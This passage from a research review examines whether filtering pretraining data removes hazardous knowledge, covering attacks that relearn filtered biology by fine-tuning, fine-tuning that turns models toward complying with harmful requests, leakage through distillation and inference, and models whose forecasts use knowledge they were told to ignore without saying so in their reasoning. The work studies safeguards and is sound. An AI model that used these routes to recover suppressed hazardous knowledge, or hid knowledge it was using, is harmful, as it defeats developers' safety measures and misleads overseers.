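If a model has information that its answers do not show, a little further training on unrelated text may bring it out. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Since these articles could not teach the topic, any recovery would have come from information already in the weights. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. An unfiltered model with circuit breaking quickly regained its knowledge, which suggests that the method had suppressed the information without removing it.

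The researchers then trained the models on the topic, using 24,453 biology papers, including papers that the test questions were based on. The two passes through these papers totalled 305 million tokens and about 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences, as one would expect if they had to learn the facts from the beginning.

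The speed of relearning is an imperfect measure of ignorance because it also depends on how easily a model learns. Glarou and Jaggi trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text with medical content filtered out, while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match a model trained on unfiltered text, it needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model trained on filtered text without those adjustments.

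Training on 305 million tokens is not a large obstacle either. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and EleutherAI concedes that anyone who can run 100 updates can almost certainly run thousands. It expects good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing information in the prompt. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

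### Adding false documents

EleutherAI also tested whether giving a model false information would protect it better than leaving the information out. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice. The other changed the papers radically and filled them with references to school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed these documents into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

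The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test. They did not help on the other measures, and often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. False statements should not teach correct answers, so EleutherAI suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to use cues in the test. It also suspects that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent false account that a model could come to believe. If familiarity with the language did raise the scores, a small rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy after training on biology text is weak evidence that a model has learned the dangerous facts.

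### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering may keep a model from learning facts more reliably than it keeps the model from learning a kind of behaviour. EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to lead into compliance with examples in the prompt. The researchers hypothesise that a particular scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise information and can be learned from many kinds of text. The models in this test were small.

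### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the size the researchers call medium, the unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score.

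They describe this as a 33 percent relative reduction. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the chance level of 25 percent, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, or one third. By the guessing formula, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 percent of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8 percent.

The percentage is sensitive to small changes because the scores are so close to chance. If the two errors are independent, the reduction could plausibly be between 28 and 39 percent. The percentage also depends on the assumption that a model without knowledge would score exactly 25 percent. If cues in the options raised that score to 28 percent, the same 2.9-point drop would be a reduction of 51 percent.

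The same calculation for EleutherAI's models, using all 1,273 biology questions, gives a reduction of 46 percent for the strong filter and 42 percent for the weak one. The two experiments are thus closer by this measure than by raw drop, which was 12 to 13 points at EleutherAI and about 3 in the other experiment. EleutherAI's raw drop was larger mainly because its unfiltered model could answer about three times as many of the questions without guessing.

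At the chosen threshold, Anthropic's filter did not significantly harm performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology questions, prose or code. Results for mathematics were noisier, with some thresholds lowering the score and others raising it.

The experiment is also a reason to distrust classifier scores as evidence of what a filter removes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on labelled test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. They then tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, but the combined filter slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of reducing it. They discovered this only after training models on the filtered data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the labelled documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that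 these differed too much from real pretraining text.

### The gpt-oss comparison

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss seem to suggest the opposite. The company filtered the model's data and halved several biology datasets. To estimate the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, using the same data, so that refusals would not hide what either model knew.

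The two models performed similarly on general tests of science and mathematics, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It did not, and gpt-oss scored about as well as one would predict from its general ability. They conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. They add that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, presumably because the model has already learned much of what such text contains.

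OpenAI and EleutherAI most likely found such different effects because they removed different amounts of text. EleutherAI deleted every document with two or more of its listed terms, while OpenAI kept about half of the biology datasets it reduced. If recall depends on the order of magnitude of a fact's mentions, cutting them from 1,000 to 500 should matter little. OpenAI also reports that the gpt-oss models trained on trillions of tokens, so even half of a dataset may have repeated most facts often enough for the models to learn them.

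The comparison is also much less sensitive than one with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Wallace and colleagues do not describe o4-mini as having the same design or training length as gpt-oss, so a difference in biology performance could have other causes. OpenAI may also have used its filter for hazardous material on both models, since it built the filter for the earlier GPT-4o. In that case, the comparison would measure only the effect of halving the biology datasets. An effect as small as Anthropic's 2.9 points would be hard to detect with this comparison.

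A less reassuring explanation is that gpt-oss is capable enough to make up for missing facts. It can reason at length before answering, and in several of the biology tests a model must find the fault in an experiment, which takes reasoning as well as recall. In studies of small models, the effect of filtering grew with size. Rathi and Radford found this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and in the work that Anthropic describes, the gap between models trained with and without a topic widened up to 5 billion. But Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, which may not capture what a larger model can work out step by step.

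The amount of text removed and the lack of a matched comparison model are enough to explain OpenAI's result, so that result does little to undermine EleutherAI's finding for models of 6.9 billion parameters. It does suggest that a developer cannot assume a large model lacks knowledge of a topic just because its training data contained less about it.

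## Inference from the text that remains

A capable model can infer what a filter removed only if the remaining text implies it. If models reliably made such inferences from facts scattered across their training documents, which is called out-of-context reasoning, a developer would have to filter out both a dangerous fact and everything that implies it.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses a wider definition, which requires only that the reasoning not appear in the context window, the text a model can process at one time. One example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons in context if it writes down the year, 1989, before naming Camilo José Cela. If it names Cela immediately, it has presumably combined the two facts internally, because it is unlikely to have memorised that combination.

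A correct answer can also come from premises in the prompt, such as EleutherAI's biology abstracts, or from memory of a document that the filter missed. Researchers can rule out a missed document by testing an invented fact that appears in no text outside the experiment. They can also remove the premises from the training text. A model that had inferred the conclusion should then fail to reach it, whereas a model that had memorized it from a missed document would still answer correctly.

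### The unnamed city

The idea dates from 2023. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions stating that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and the model answered in German when prompted as Pangolin, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test with facts that no single document stated. They wanted to know whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints that remain after filtering.

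In the best-known of their five tasks, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, and the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts City 50337 somewhere on a large circle. A few more distances narrow it down to one spot, but the model still has to know from pretraining which city is there. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match any the model had memorised.

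Ten copies of the model were each trained on about 5,000 examples per place. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent.

| Task | Training text | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
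|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from labelled places | Which city each label stands for | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between similar coins |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | The definition of each function | Most simple definitions right, weaker on those that multiply and then add |
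| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions without names | Which two functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how weak each piece of evidence can be. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8. One head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 8/7, and one tail multiplies them by 2/3. Starting from even odds, 80 heads and 20 tails raise them to only about 13 to 1. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that distinguishing the two coins with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. Their models were often wrong about the bias when asked, but models trained on the 0.8 coin gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than models trained on the 0.7 coin did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could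 tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

A model asked to define an unknown function might also answer "x + 14" correctly only because it sometimes gives that answer regardless of what it was trained on. The researchers therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about a different function, and counted only success above that rate.

In another comparison, they put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it write out any reasoning. It essentially failed on the locations, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore probably stored the conclusion in their weights during training, rather than memorising the documents and working out the answer only when asked.

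Combining inferences was harder. The models beat the baseline by only 6 percent when they had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, even though they had been trained to do this with other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. This is only weak evidence that larger models infer more, because the two may differ in more than size.

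It is uncertain how far these results apply to pretraining. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of relevant hints, and in most tasks each hint included a label, such as "City 50337", that the model could link to what it learned. In a filtered web corpus, hints are scattered among millions of unrelated documents and usually share no label. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to be able to make the much more complex inferences that matter for safety yet, but they also said that the variety of pretraining text might make inference easier.

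### Tests at pretraining scale

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models trained from scratch on general text. The models had to give a person's birth year, which they could find only through a second person, without writing down the intermediate step. The facts were in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them. Most did little better than random guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, which used 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens and cost roughly $100,000 each. Even for these models, 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing.

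EleutherAI's models were somewhat smaller than the ones in which this ability barely appeared, and were trained on about half as much text. They might have scored near chance on the cloze test even if the remaining biology text had implied many of the answers. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about what a much larger filtered model would infer.

But the birth-year test only measures whether a model can link two facts while it answers. In the coin task, the model accumulates hints during training, and each weight update can store a little of the conclusion, so a model that fails the birth-year test may still succeed at the coin task.

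The amount of training may also matter. Ye and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on symbolic data. According to Evans's *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), the networks first memorised facts, then learned to combine them in cases that resembled their training data, and only later in cases that did not.

### Grammar without examples

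The cleanest removals come from linguistics, because a program can search for a grammatical construction more reliably than a classifier can recognise a topic such as virology. The models are also small enough for researchers to retrain many times. Linguists run these experiments because children master some constructions that they have rarely or never heard, which has led many linguists to conclude that part of grammar must be innate. If a language model can learn a construction without examples, the remaining text must contain evidence for it.

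Patil and colleagues (2024) developed a method called Filtered Corpus Training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the sentences containing it from a body of Wikipedia text and trained new models on the rest. The models still learned the phenomena, and removing the sentences generally had only modest effects.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, using text of the kind and amount that children encounter. They tested four phenomena, including the rule that allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" Models did better than chance after training on only 10 million words, and the amount of direct evidence explained little of the difference between models and children. But the models improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew.

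Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, also looked for the remaining text that models infer from. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, removed them, and repeated other text to keep the amount of training equal. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Random guessing would pass (1/2)⁴, or 6.25 percent, of the items. Models trained on the full text passed about 70 percent, and models trained without any known examples passed 47 percent.

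Missed examples are an unlikely explanation. The search had found 17 of 18 examples in a sample checked by hand. To test the effect of missing a few hundred, Misra and Mahowald left 300 scrambled phrases, such as "five beautiful a days", in the training text. The results hardly changed. In another version, they scrambled every example. The resulting models passed 37 percent of the tests on the scrambled order and about 43 percent on the correct order, which was absent from their training text.

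The researchers also removed text from which the models might have inferred the missing construction, including phrases like "a few days" and sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, as in "6 months is a long time". The models then gave the construction a clearly lower probability. Removing a larger amount of text at random had less effect. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do. When the researchers evened out the two frequencies, the models again gave the construction a lower probability, so what looks like reasoning about grammar may rest partly on simple statistics.

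Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used a method that finds them without a prior guess. An influence function estimates how a measure f of the model's behaviour would change if one sentence were missing from the training data:

change in f ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the loss on sentence i depends on each weight, and q describes how f depends on each weight. Here f measures how strongly the model favours grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. The matrix H corrects for the curvature of the training loss. A sentence gets a high score if learning to predict it also strengthens that preference for grammatical sentences.

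For each of Patil's 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that displayed it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Retraining without those 60,000 lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than retraining without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models.

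The influential sentences tended to share part of the structure of the missing ones. For example, in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", a model must choose "themselves" over "herself" to match "adults", even though "Victoria" is nearer. One influential sentence for this choice was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of pronoun but nothing as distracting as "Victoria" before it. Nobody checked a sample by hand for sentences the filters had missed, so some of the 60,000 may still have been direct examples.

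Form seems to be easier to infer than meaning. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) studied the expression "let alone", which occurs fewer than 300 times in the same 100-million-word corpus. It needs a negation, so "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate" is wrong. Small models scored 88 to 99 percent on this rule and two others, and still scored 92 to 98 percent when "let alone" and three similar expressions were removed from the training text.

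The meaning test used sentences such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", which implies that the red crate is heavier. A model passed an item only if it was right both with the original colours and with the colours swapped. The models scored 4.9 percent, below the chance level of 25 percent. The score may have been so low because a model that ignores "let alone" and assigns a higher probability to one colour order gets one version right and the other wrong. The much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94 percent.

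Small models trained on the full text scored 4.9 percent, so the filter did not cause this failure. Because these models never learned the meaning from examples, the experiment cannot show whether a model that does could also infer it without them.

To find out where the models' knowledge of form came from, Scivetti and colleagues also removed every sentence containing "let", or every sentence containing "alone", from the training data. Accuracy on two of the three rules fell to between 0 and 6 percent, which suggests that the models had learned the expression partly from how the two words are used elsewhere. On the rule about negation, models that had never encountered either word still scored 63 percent, so some of the success on that test did not depend on knowledge of "let alone".

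### Leakage through a teacher model

A model can also learn removed information from another model's predictions. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher's training data had no gap, the student can learn about the removed topic from those predictions, even when every sentence it trains on has gone through the filter.

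In ordinary pretraining, the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. In distillation, it depends on the teacher's probability for every token v in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ t(v) log₂ s(v)

Here t(v) is the teacher's probability for the token and s(v) is the student's. Suppose the filter for Neptune keeps the sentence "Voyager 2 flew past Uranus", and the teacher gives " Neptune" a probability of 20 percent after "past". Ordinary training would make only " Uranus" more likely. Distillation also pushes the student towards 20 percent for " Neptune". The token adds 2.0 bits to the student's loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.1 percent, and 0.46 bits if the student gives it 20 percent. Over many such sentences, the student can learn which contexts suit a word that never appears in its text.

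In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student model to match a teacher model's predictions for images of handwritten digits, but left every image of a 3 out of the student's training set. The teacher's predictions for the other digits contained small probabilities for 3, which were higher for images that looked more like one. After the researchers adjusted a single number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

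Filtering the text more strictly does not solve this problem, because the information is in the teacher's probabilities. A developer could set the probability for " Neptune" to zero, but a topic such as virology has no short list of words to block. Using a teacher with the same gap is safer. If the student trains only on synthetic text written by the teacher, the developer can at least filter that text.

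### Does a capable model rederive what is missing?

A common objection to filtering, which Thinking Machines also raises, is that the knowledge and reasoning that make a model useful also allow it to reconstruct whatever the filter removed. A model that knows chemistry, and has learned from news reports and novels that bombs exist, could work out how to build one. On this view, a filter could prevent this only by removing chemistry too.

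The objection is right about some knowledge, but it cannot be right about all of it, because reasoning cannot supply information that the text does not contain. Let v be a possible value of the missing fact and T the remaining text. By Bayes' rule,

P(v | T) = P(T | v) × P(v) / P(T)

If the remaining text T is equally likely whichever value v is true (P(T | v) is the same for every v), the text doesn't change the probability of any value. If sixteen values were equally plausible beforehand, even a perfect reasoner would choose the right one only one time in sixteen.

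Arbitrary details are hard to infer from the text that remains. No general law implies that Einstein died in Princeton, for example, but sentences about his job there make it a good guess, so a filter has to remove those too. Oji and colleagues' model could not infer such facts from Persian text that never named the subject.

General rules are at the other extreme. A grammatical rule affects a large share of all sentences, and a law of nature affects a large share of those in scientific writing. Each sentence may be only a weak hint of the rule, but there are millions of them. Deleting every explicit statement of such a rule therefore does little to keep a model from learning it, and deleting the hints as well removes ordinary knowledge, as Shilov and colleagues' strict biology filter did.

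Neptune falls between these extremes. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) recounts that astronomers could have explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by errors of observation, or by a failure of Newton's law so far from the Sun. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams correctly chose an unseen planet but got some of its details wrong. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), they put its average distance from the Sun at 36 and 37 times that of the Earth, when it is about 30, and made the planet too massive. A heavier planet farther away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in, so the two were hard to tell apart from the records. A model with the same gap could infer that the planet exists and roughly where to look, but it could not learn the name Neptune from the orbit of Uranus.

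A dangerous laboratory procedure probably mixes general rules with arbitrary details. Suppose it depends on a temperature, a duration and a concentration, each with ten plausible values, which makes 1,000 combinations. If a model can use general chemistry to rule out all but three values of each, 27 combinations remain. The model still cannot tell which one works, but someone with a laboratory could test all 27. The filter's protection then depends on how long each test takes and how much it costs.

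The experiments so far leave it largely unclear whether models actually make the inferences that their remaining training data allows, because most used small models or models that had to answer at once. A model that can write out its reasoning could recall the premises from its weights and work through them step by step. Strictly speaking, this is reasoning in context, but it would still defeat the filter. A direct test would give a large filtered model time to reason and compare it with a second model whose training data lacked the premises as well as the filtered facts. If only the first model recovered those facts, inference would be the likely cause.

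## What a model believes where its text stops

A language model can answer a question about a topic removed from its training data even when the remaining text does not imply an answer. The answer may express a false belief, or it may only be the most likely continuation of that question and have no effect on anything else the model writes.

### What counts as a belief

As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it rates the claim as probable however the question is worded, and uses it when reasoning about other things. Suppose a model trained on no text about Neptune gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent when asked whether Uranus is the outermost planet, and 70 percent when asked whether any planet lies beyond Uranus. Only one of these answers can be "yes", so the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Because they don't, this model has no belief about an eighth planet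 and just tends to answer "yes". A model that believed Uranus was the outermost planet would give the second "yes" a low probability.

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because the models only predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise predict text better if it separates true claims from false ones. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They leave open whether any model meets them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) is more cautious about attributing beliefs to simple chat systems, and describes them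 instead as playing characters who have beliefs. The working definition doesn't settle this dispute, but it identifies a pattern that helps predict a model's other answers, which is what a developer needs to know about a gap.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned the idea into tests. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Then they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation, and used probes to check whether Llama's internal representation of the claim resembled its representations of true statements.

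When a carefully written prompt supplied the claim, the model used it in the oven code and the budget. But the model often gave the claim up when challenged, and the probes still separated it from true statements. Claims trained into the model with tens of thousands of false documents usually survived, unless they contradicted basic science or history. So while the prompt that supplied a claim is still in place, the model's use of the claim in further reasoning is only weak evidence that the model believes it.

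### Belief and playing a part

A prompt can also make a model speak as someone who holds a belief. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes chat systems as continuing a conversation the way a character described in the prompt would, drawing on the novels, interviews and biographies in their training data. When asked how many planets there are, a modern model playing an astronomer of 1790 will answer "seven", as will a model trained on text that never mentions Neptune.

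Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked inside the model for the difference between playing a role and believing it. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected false statements the person would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's day that an invisible aether carries light. A probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

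The prompted model stayed in character on every question about its identity. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers made its worldview even more convincing, but the probe score of the old beliefs rose only from 0.38 to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned model defended the old beliefs 14 percent of the time.

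A longer form of character training had more effect. The model then defended the old beliefs 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them in 70 percent of follow-up questions, though the probe score still rose by only 0.12. The difference between playing a part and holding a belief is therefore one of degree, and this model looks closer to belief on the behavioural tests than on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

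### talkie, a model from 1930

Every model has a gap in its training data that covers everything after the date its text ends. When Slocum and colleagues asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 about events after its cutoff, it declined to answer about half the time. In their other tests, it often favored false versions in which a surprising event, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, had not happened. Models seem to assume that things went on as before after their text ends.

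Researchers have widened this gap to nearly a century by training models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model released in April 2026. It was trained on 260 billion tokens from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931.

To see where the model's knowledge ends, researchers measured its loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature. Average loss by decade rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. High loss doesn't show that the model believes an event is impossible. A sentence about a satellite launch, for example, is hard to predict partly because its vocabulary is new to the model.

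Talkie's answers about the future are more direct evidence, though they come from single conversations. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes a 2026 with a billion Europeans, iron railroads across the continent, and steamships that link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The model apparently drew this future from much older books, because nothing in its training makes it answer as of the last year of its text.

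When asked about a second world war, talkie answers that one is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then warns of "smouldering animosities" and names China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. The answer is too hedged to show a firm belief in peace. It is also less reliable as evidence because some text about the actual war got into the training data.

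Levine and his co-authors filtered the data with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but old books carry later introductions and footnotes, and catalogues contain wrong dates. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters knew of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training added another modern influence, because Claude models graded talkie's answers and wrote the other side of its practice conversations.

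A model can also pick up something new from its prompt. Levine and his co-authors tested this with models trained on pre-1931 text. They showed the models a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models did far worse than those trained on web text, but improved slowly with size. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

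The comparison model has the same design as talkie and used the same amount of computation, but it is a looser match than the unfiltered twins in filtering experiments. It learned from modern web pages, so its text differs in style, subject and quality as well as date. Scanning errors alone make a large difference. In controlled tests, training on conventionally scanned text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. Removing questions that make no sense for 1930 roughly halved talkie's deficit on standard tests, and the remaining deficit may have little to do with missing knowledge.

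Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study how people today picture the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, they point out that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff. They also warn against treating a historical model's answers as the beliefs of people in 1930. Its training text over-represents people who published, and a model trained on many decades of text may not reflect the beliefs of any one decade.

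### Testing a cutoff with 2,344 events

In June 2026 Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained it on 54 billion tokens, making about two and a half passes through them. To keep modern language out of post-training, they built each example answer almost entirely from words in the historical passage it drew on.

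The researchers tested the cutoff with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. The first measure was surprise, the loss per byte on a description of the event and its year. The second was recall, tested on 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. They described each event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. A strict score required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. A relaxed score required only the detail.

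| Model (chat version where there is one) | Cutoff | Surprise before / after cutoff | Recall before cutoff, strict / relaxed | Recall after cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.32 / 1.87 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 / 1.62 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 / 2.19 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 / 1.96 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% |

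TypewriterLM's rise of 0.39 bits per byte adds up to 39 bits over a 100-byte description, which makes the text about 500 billion times less probable. The rise is an average over more than a thousand events, so a handful of leaked ones would barely change it, but testing recall can expose a single leak.

Recall has the opposite weakness, because a model may fail to recall an event that was in its data. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled nothing from after its cutoff, which would be reassuring if it had recalled more than 0.5 percent of the events before it. A rough correction is to divide recall after the cutoff by recall before it:

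share of later events leaked ≈ recall after cutoff / recall before cutoff

This gives 1.7 percent for talkie and 3.0 percent for TypewriterLM, reversing their order in the table. Both estimates rest on fewer than ten recalled events. They are too low if leaked events appear in fewer documents than older ones, and too high if the relaxed score included lucky guesses.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to library catalogues that date a series by its first volume. One model version could explain the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because later volumes of the House of Representatives journal, which began in 1789, had passed the filter. TypewriterLM also learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882.

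### Pretended cutoffs

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often tell a modern model to ignore everything after a date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* The instruction changed the answer to direct questions, such as who is president, about 82.5 percent of the time. It also shifted word definitions towards older meanings in about 70 percent of cases.

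It worked only 19.2 percent of the time when the later event affected the answer but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. Models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions, succeeding 48 to 72 percent of the time.

Prompting can help too. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On questions about hidden causes, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Telling the same model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the model then wrote down later events and reasoned from them.

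They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 named historical events had ever occurred, using only events that it could date correctly. With a cutoff in the year of the event, it gave the required "no" 67 percent of the time under the plain instruction and 91 percent under the best prompt. This test measures how well a model acts ignorant, since it can reliably answer "no" only by using its knowledge of when the event happened. A model that had never seen the name in training might well answer "yes" to a plausible-sounding battle.

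Forecasting reveals more, because hidden knowledge improves a forecast even when the model never mentions it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only information available before 2023. Some outcomes came before every model's real cutoff and some after. The researchers scored each forecast by (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

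Models forecast much better when the outcome was in their training data. The instruction removed 48 percent of this advantage. Human forecasters scored about the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), so harder questions do not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended sooner, on questions from late 2024 that fell before DeepSeek's cutoff (0.136 against 0.204). On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

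The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. In reasoning models, 98.8 percent of the traces did not mention later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. When asked how likely a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine was by the start of 2024, one model cited a base rate of 10 to 20 percent and then answered 4 percent. Knowledge of the outcome may have lowered its estimate.

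This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that reasoning models pretend better, but the two experiments reward different things. A reasoning model can work out that someone in 2018 would have expected the Olympics in 2020, and say so, but it can't work out in the same way what probability it would have given to a ceasefire if it had never learned the outcome.

A modern model playing a part can still imitate period writing more convincingly than a model trained on period text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions whose answers come from texts of 1831 to 1930. When models only assigned probabilities to given answers, talkie's base version chose the authentic one in 39.5 percent of fill-in-the-gap questions, against 18.2 percent for its web-trained counterpart. But when models wrote passages in a period voice, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and talkie's chat version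 32.9, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

The modern models' passages were recognisable as pastiche because they overused "thee" and "thou" and exaggerated women's piety. When reasoning models were shown one of their own weak answers beside the authentic text, they picked the authentic text 71 to 84 percent of the time. talkie's advantage is in the probabilities it gives to old text, which are closer to the working definition of belief, although part of that advantage comes from matching the period's style.

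### How a gap changes beliefs about what remains

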